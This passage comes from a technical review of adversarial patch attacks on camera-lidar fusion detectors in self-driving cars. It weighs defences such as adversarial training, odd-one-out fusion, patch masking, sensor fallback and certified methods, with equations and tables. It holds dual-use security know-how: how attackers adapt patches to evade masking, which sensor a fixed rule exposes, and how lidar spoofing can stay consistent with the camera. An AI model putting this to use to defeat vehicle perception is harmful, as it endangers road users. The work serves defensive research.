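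Less is public about commercial vehicles. Cheng and colleagues list Waymo and Momenta among the companies that combine cameras with lidar, and Tesla as one that relies on cameras, but they don't say at what stage Waymo or Momenta merges the data. A company may also run several detectors side by side, with a fusion detector as only one of them. The experiments establish a weakness in a type of network, but it is unknown how many vehicles on the road depend on that type.

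### A test with both sensors running

The most useful next experiment would record a printed patch with a real camera and lidar mounted on the same moving vehicle. It could take place on a closed track, with a safety driver in full control and soft dummies in place of people and cars. Researchers could run every detector on the same recordings afterwards, which would allow a fair comparison and make the test safer, since no detector would steer the vehicle.

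Each run would use the optimised patch, a random print of the same size on the same paper, or no print. Comparing the optimised patch with the random print would show what the pattern adds, and comparing the random print with the bare surface would show whether a large sheet changes the camera or lidar data enough to matter. The runs should cover both object and road patches, several speeds from walking pace to about 50 km/h, and starts from a standstill.

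The detectors should include BEVFusion-PKU, which failed against the road patch; at least one fusion detector that withstood it, such as TransFusion; and a lidar-only detector. If the lidar-only detector finds the dummy in frames where a fusion detector misses it, the misleading camera image must be the cause. Because the attack is white-box, each fusion detector would need its own printed patch.

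For each run, the researchers would report the distance at which the detector first found the dummy and the largest number of consecutive frames in which it missed it. They would then pass the detections to a tracker and a planner, and note whether the planner ordered the vehicle to brake while it still had enough distance to stop. A patch that lowers the detector's scores but never delays braking until it is too late to stop would reveal a flaw in the detector but would not endanger traffic, at least with that tracker and planner.

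The number of runs also matters. If the optimised patch caused no late braking in 30 runs under the same conditions, the true rate could still be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence. But if the patch succeeded in most of even a few runs, that would be enough to show that a printed patch can defeat a fusion detector with both sensors working.

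## Defences and their costs

Developers can try to protect a fusion detector against camera-only patches by changing the network, training it on attacked examples, cleaning the image before fusion, or no longer using the camera when something looks wrong. Researchers appear to have tried only network changes on BEVFusion, and none of these defences on TransFusion. Nobody seems to have published either detector's accuracy against patches with a defence in place, so most of the evidence comes from other networks and attacks.

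A test of a defence is convincing only if the attacker knows about the defence and can adapt to it. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) point out in *MMCert*, a paper on defences with mathematical guarantees, that stronger attacks have broken most defences without such guarantees. They name adversarial training as an exception.

### Changing the image backbone

Cheng and colleagues recommend ResNet-50 over a Swin Transformer as the image backbone, based on the sensitivity map for their retrained BEVFusion-MIT. They computed the map against the retrained network, so the optimisation had adapted to the change, but a sensitivity map cannot replace testing with a patch attack.

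Following the recommendation may reduce accuracy only slightly in ordinary driving. Cheng and colleagues consider globally sensitive and object-sensitive detectors about equally accurate on clean data, and the published figures support this. But the comparison is between different detectors, so it does not show how a new backbone would affect the accuracy of any one of them.

Even if the change works, it protects only against background patches. The ResNet-based detectors still lost most of their score for the vehicle with a patch on its rear, so a developer would need another defence against object patches.

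### Training on attacked examples

Adversarial training shows the network attacked inputs during training, together with the correct answers. With $\theta$ for the weights of a detector $F$, $\tilde{x}$ for the attacked input and $\mathcal{Y}$ for the true boxes, Tu and colleagues write the goal as

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\tilde{x}} L\big(F(\tilde{x};\theta), \mathcal{Y}\big)\right]$$

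The attacker raises the detector's loss $L$, and training then changes the weights to lower it. Optimising a new adversarial object at every training step would have taken too much computation, so Tu and colleagues kept one rooftop object throughout. They updated it five times for every update of the detector, so the attack kept adapting as the detector improved.

In a second version, they added feature-denoising blocks to the image backbone. These average features across the image to smooth out disturbances. They also tested JPEG compression, which removes fine detail and needs no retraining. The table gives their results for the MMF detector on XENITH. An attack counts as successful if it hides the car or creates a false box.

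| Defence | Cars hidden | Successful attacks | Clean average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.2% | 49.8% | 84.6 |
| JPEG compression | 43.2% | 49.6% | 84.5 |
| Adversarial training | 7.8% | 15.0% | about 84.1 |
| Adversarial training and feature denoising | 3.6% | 10.8% | 84.0 |

With both measures, the optimised object hid fewer cars than a random object had hidden from the undefended detector (5.1%), and clean accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. JPEG compression did nothing to prevent missed cars. Tu and colleagues suggest that the object did not rely on fine detail because it had to work at many angles and distances. A printed patch has to do the same, so JPEG compression would probably fail against it too.

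The training was less effective against false boxes, which appeared in 11.8% of cases without a defence and in 7.5% with both measures, compared with 4.2% for random objects. Retraining does not correct the small mismatches between image and lidar positions that help to cause the false boxes.

It is unclear whether Tu and colleagues optimised a new object against the detector after adversarial training, which would have been a harder test. The object also changed the lidar data, although nearly all of its effect on XENITH came through the image. The results therefore suggest that adversarial training can correct much of the weakness in the image features, but not that it would stop a patch on a car's rear or on the road. Tu and colleagues warn that it may not protect against kinds of attack not used in training.

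### A fusion layer that can leave out one input

In *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (2021), Yang, Lin and colleagues proposed changing the fusion step instead of the whole detector. They are not the group that designed DeepInteraction. They added a small network that compares the features from all the inputs to detect one that is inconsistent with the others. For $k$ inputs, it outputs $k+1$ probabilities, one for each input that it is corrupted and one that all the inputs are clean.

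The fusion layer contains $k+1$ small networks. Each of the first $k$ ignores one input, and the last uses them all. With $z$ for the features, $e_i$ for these networks and $o_i$ for the probabilities, the fused result is

$$z_{\text{fused}} = \sum_{i=1}^{k+1} o_i(z)\, e_i(z)$$

If the comparison gives a probability of 0.9 that the camera is corrupted, the version that ignores the camera gets 90% of the weight. Yang and colleagues trained the comparison and fusion networks on clean data and on data with one attacked input. They left the feature extractors unchanged, and on KITTI they had to train only about 3% of the model's parameters.

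The experiments used 2D detection with three inputs: a colour image, a depth map from lidar and a depth map calculated from stereo camera images. The attack added noise, computed in ten steps, that could change every pixel of one input by up to 16 levels out of 256. The table gives average precision at KITTI's moderate difficulty when the attack altered only the colour image.

| Fusion method | Cars, clean | Cars, attacked | Pedestrians, clean | Pedestrians, attacked |
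|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary concatenation | 93.5 | 14.3 | 81.5 | 10.7 |
| Odd-one-out fusion | 90.6 | 85.1 | 79.9 | 73.9 |
| Trained without the colour image | – | 90.4 | – | 80.1 |

The defence restored most of the lost accuracy but lowered accuracy for cars on clean data by about three points. The attacker knew the complete defended network and optimised the noise against it, so this was the strongest test of an adapted attack among the defences without a guarantee.

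The method's benefit for a vehicle with cameras and one lidar is less clear. Yang and colleagues limited their claims to three or more inputs, where two intact ones can outvote the third. With only two, the comparison network can detect a mismatch but can't use a majority to identify which input is wrong. It could still learn to recognise features that look abnormal in themselves, but an attacker can try to avoid those.

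The third input in the KITTI test, a stereo depth map, also came from cameras. The attacks altered the colour image and the depth map separately, but a printed patch would appear in both stereo views and might corrupt both inputs at once. The lidar would then disagree with the other two inputs. Yang and colleagues left physical attacks to future work.

The idea has not become a standard defence. In 2026, Khan and colleagues still listed the lack of defences that account for consistency between sensors as a research gap. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, from the same year, recommends that future designs estimate each sensor's reliability, check sensors against each other and switch away from one that fails.

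### Removing the patch from the image

Another approach is to find the patch and mask it before the image reaches the detector. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026), a paper on attacks against driving systems, cites several such defences for object detectors, including Segment and Complete, Adversarial Pixel Masking and PAD. According to the camera–radar study, defence research in autonomous driving has focused on single-sensor systems, and there seem to be no published results for masking in a camera–lidar detector.

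Masking should suit fusion detectors well. In the earlier invented example, an extreme value in one image feature made the detector miss the object, but erasing the feature barely lowered the score. Masking a patch would replace the extreme value with something close to an erased feature. TransFusion and BEVFusion-MIT also still performed well when Zhu and colleagues blanked three of the six cameras. A fusion detector could therefore tolerate a mask that covers too much, unlike a camera-only detector.

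How much the mask harms detection depends on what else it removes. Advertisements, shop signs and road markings can resemble patches, and masking a pedestrian's patterned coat would remove evidence of the pedestrian. The loss would matter most for distant objects, which have few lidar points.

An attacker who knows about the mask can optimise against both networks at once. If $L(p)$ is low when pattern $p$ hides the object and $D(p)$ measures how strongly the patch finder reacts to it, the attacker looks for

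$$\arg\min_p \; L(p) + \mu D(p)$$

where $\mu$ sets how much stealth matters. Cheng and colleagues suggest that an attacker could hide the pattern in natural textures such as dirt or rust, which might also make it harder for a network to find. But disguise has a price. The AdvRoad posters were much less successful when they had to resemble road surface, so a patch finder could be useful even if attackers can evade it, because it limits the patterns they can use.

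### When the camera and lidar disagree

A vehicle could also run separate camera and lidar detectors and compare their results. If the lidar detector reports a car 8 metres ahead and the camera detector reports nothing, something may be wrong. Cheng and colleagues accept that such a check might raise an alarm, but object that it would still be unclear which sensor to trust. The detectors would report the same thing whether a patch was hiding a real car or someone was spoofing the lidar to create a false one.

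One defence is to trust the lidar over the camera, because the camera is easier to attack. Trusting the lidar is also safer in this example, since braking for a car that isn't there is usually less dangerous than driving into a real one.

However, with a fixed rule, attackers would know which sensor to target, and the lidar-only attacks on Baidu Apollo may have succeeded because Apollo favoured the lidar. Experiments by Tu and colleagues also suggest that the camera gives some protection against attacks on the lidar. Objects designed through the fusion detector's lidar branch hid fewer than 10% of cars from it, while those designed against a lidar-only detector hid about a quarter to a third. An attacker might use a patch to make the vehicle ignore its camera, and then attack the lidar.

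More elaborate attacks may cause no disagreement between the camera and lidar. Khan and colleagues describe "frustum attacks", which tamper with the lidar in a way that stays consistent with the camera. They also simulated an attack that combined an infrared laser with lidar spoofing to create false objects with high confidence. Such attacks take more equipment than a patch, so a consistency check could still make an attack more expensive.

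A more immediate problem is that an alarm triggered by every disagreement between camera and lidar detectors would go off very often in ordinary driving, because camera detectors miss many objects that lidar detectors find. In figures that Cheng and colleagues collected, camera-only versions of the two BEVFusion detectors and UVTR reach 0.227 to 0.362 mAP, compared with 0.576 to 0.649 for their lidar-only versions.

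Comparing features may work better than comparing output boxes. Yang and colleagues tested their comparison network on KITTI under four conditions: clean data and an attack on each of the three inputs. When the network received the features from each input, it correctly identified between 93.5% and 98.2% of cases in each condition. When it received differences between the boxes and confidence scores of separate detectors, the range was 86.8% to 94.4%. The feature version therefore raised a false alarm in between about 2% and 6.5% of clean cases.

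### What it costs to drop the camera

If a vehicle switches to a lidar-only detector whenever it detects a possible patch, it loses the accuracy the camera would have added each time there is a false alarm. Switching to lidar alone lowers mAP by 3.4 points for TransFusion (from 0.689 to 0.655) and by 8.8 points for BEVFusion-MIT (from 0.664 to 0.576 in its own paper's comparison).

With $F$ for the clean accuracy of the fusion detector, $L$ for that of the lidar-only detector and $f$ for the share of clean frames with a false alarm, the average accuracy on clean data is roughly

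$$F - f\,(F - L)$$

This is an approximation, because mAP over a whole dataset is not exactly the average of the mAPs of separate groups of frames. It also assumes that false alarms are no more common in frames where the camera is especially useful than in other frames.

| False-alarm rate | Average loss, TransFusion | Average loss, BEVFusion-MIT |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03 points | 0.09 points |
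| 5% | 0.17 points | 0.44 points |
| 20% | 0.7 points | 1.8 points |
| 100% (camera never used) | 3.4 points | 8.8 points |

At a false-alarm rate of 5%, either detector would lose less than half a point. But at 20 frames a second, that is an average of one false alarm per second, and objects that only the fusion detector finds could keep disappearing and reappearing. A vehicle could wait for several suspicious frames in a row before it switches, but this would give a patch more time to work.

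Whether fallback raises average accuracy depends on how common attacks are. If a share $a$ of frames contains a patch, the alarm catches a share $d$ of these, and the undefended detector's accuracy on patched frames is $P$, fallback helps when

$$a\,d\,(L - P) > (1 - a)\,f\,(F - L)$$

Zhu and colleagues' scene-long patches reduced BEVFusion-MIT to 0.491 mAP, compared with an estimated 0.597 for lidar alone. With an alarm that catches 95% of patches and has a 5% false-alarm rate, falling back to lidar alone raises average accuracy only if more than about 4% of all frames contain a patch. Real attacks would surely be much rarer, so a developer judging by average accuracy should leave the defence out.

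Average accuracy is a poor measure of this defence, which exists for the rare occasion when a patch hides the car directly ahead. A developer could limit the loss of accuracy by using the lidar-only result just for nearby objects, where patches are most effective, and keeping the fused result for distant ones, where the camera adds most. However, the vehicle would have to run a second detector all the time, and a lidar attack at close range would become more dangerous.

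### Defences with a guarantee

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the result, however well the attacker adapts. Wang and colleagues describe MMCert as the first such defence for networks with several kinds of input. Its guarantee holds as long as the attacker changes no more than a set number of elements in each input. These elements can be pixels in an image or a lidar depth map, and the attacker may give them any value.

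MMCert runs the network many times, each time on a small random sample of the elements, and takes a vote. Suppose input $i$ has $n_i$ elements, of which the method samples $k_i$ and the attacker changes $r_i$. The probability that a sample contains no changed element is

$$\rho = \prod_i \binom{n_i - r_i}{k_i} \bigg/ \binom{n_i}{k_i}$$

The attack can influence only the other samples, a share of $1-\rho$. It can therefore lower the winning answer's share of the vote, $p_A$, by at most $1-\rho$, and raise the runner-up's share, $p_B$, by at most the same amount. Apart from small rounding terms, the result is certain to stay the same if

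$$p_A - p_B \geq 2(1-\rho)$$

The method estimates the two shares from 100 samples, so the guarantee itself has a small, controlled chance of being wrong.

Wang and colleagues tested MMCert on recognising emotions from video and sound, and on labelling each pixel of a KITTI image as free road or not. In the emotion test, it guaranteed a correct answer for more than 40% of samples when an attacker could change eight video frames and eight audio frames, while an older method adapted from single-input networks guaranteed none. The proofs cover tasks with one label per input or per pixel, but not 3D detection, where the output is a list of boxes with continuous positions and sizes.

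*COMMIT* (2024) provides guarantees for multi-sensor fusion against semantic transformations. These are structured changes such as rotating an object, unlike a patch that can take any colours. The paper found fusion models more robust to these transformations than single-sensor models.

MMCert's limit is far below the size of a printed patch, even for road pixels. Each sample contains 9,000 of a KITTI image's 465,750 pixels, or about 1.9%. If the attacker changes $r$ image pixels and leaves the lidar alone, $\rho$ is about $0.981^r$. Even when the vote is unanimous, the guarantee requires $\rho$ to be at least one half, so it can cover at most 35 changed pixels. A patch that fills 2% of the image, like the smaller road patch in the nuScenes test, would change about 9,300.

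A defender could cover such a patch by sampling fewer image pixels. Wang and colleagues recommend taking fewer elements from the input that is easier to attack, and a defender who assumes the lidar is safe could include all of its data in each sample. But by the same formula, each sample could then contain at most 34 image pixels, so the detector would hardly use the camera. It would presumably lose most of the 3.4 or 8.8 points that images add in every frame, and it would have to process each frame about 100 times.
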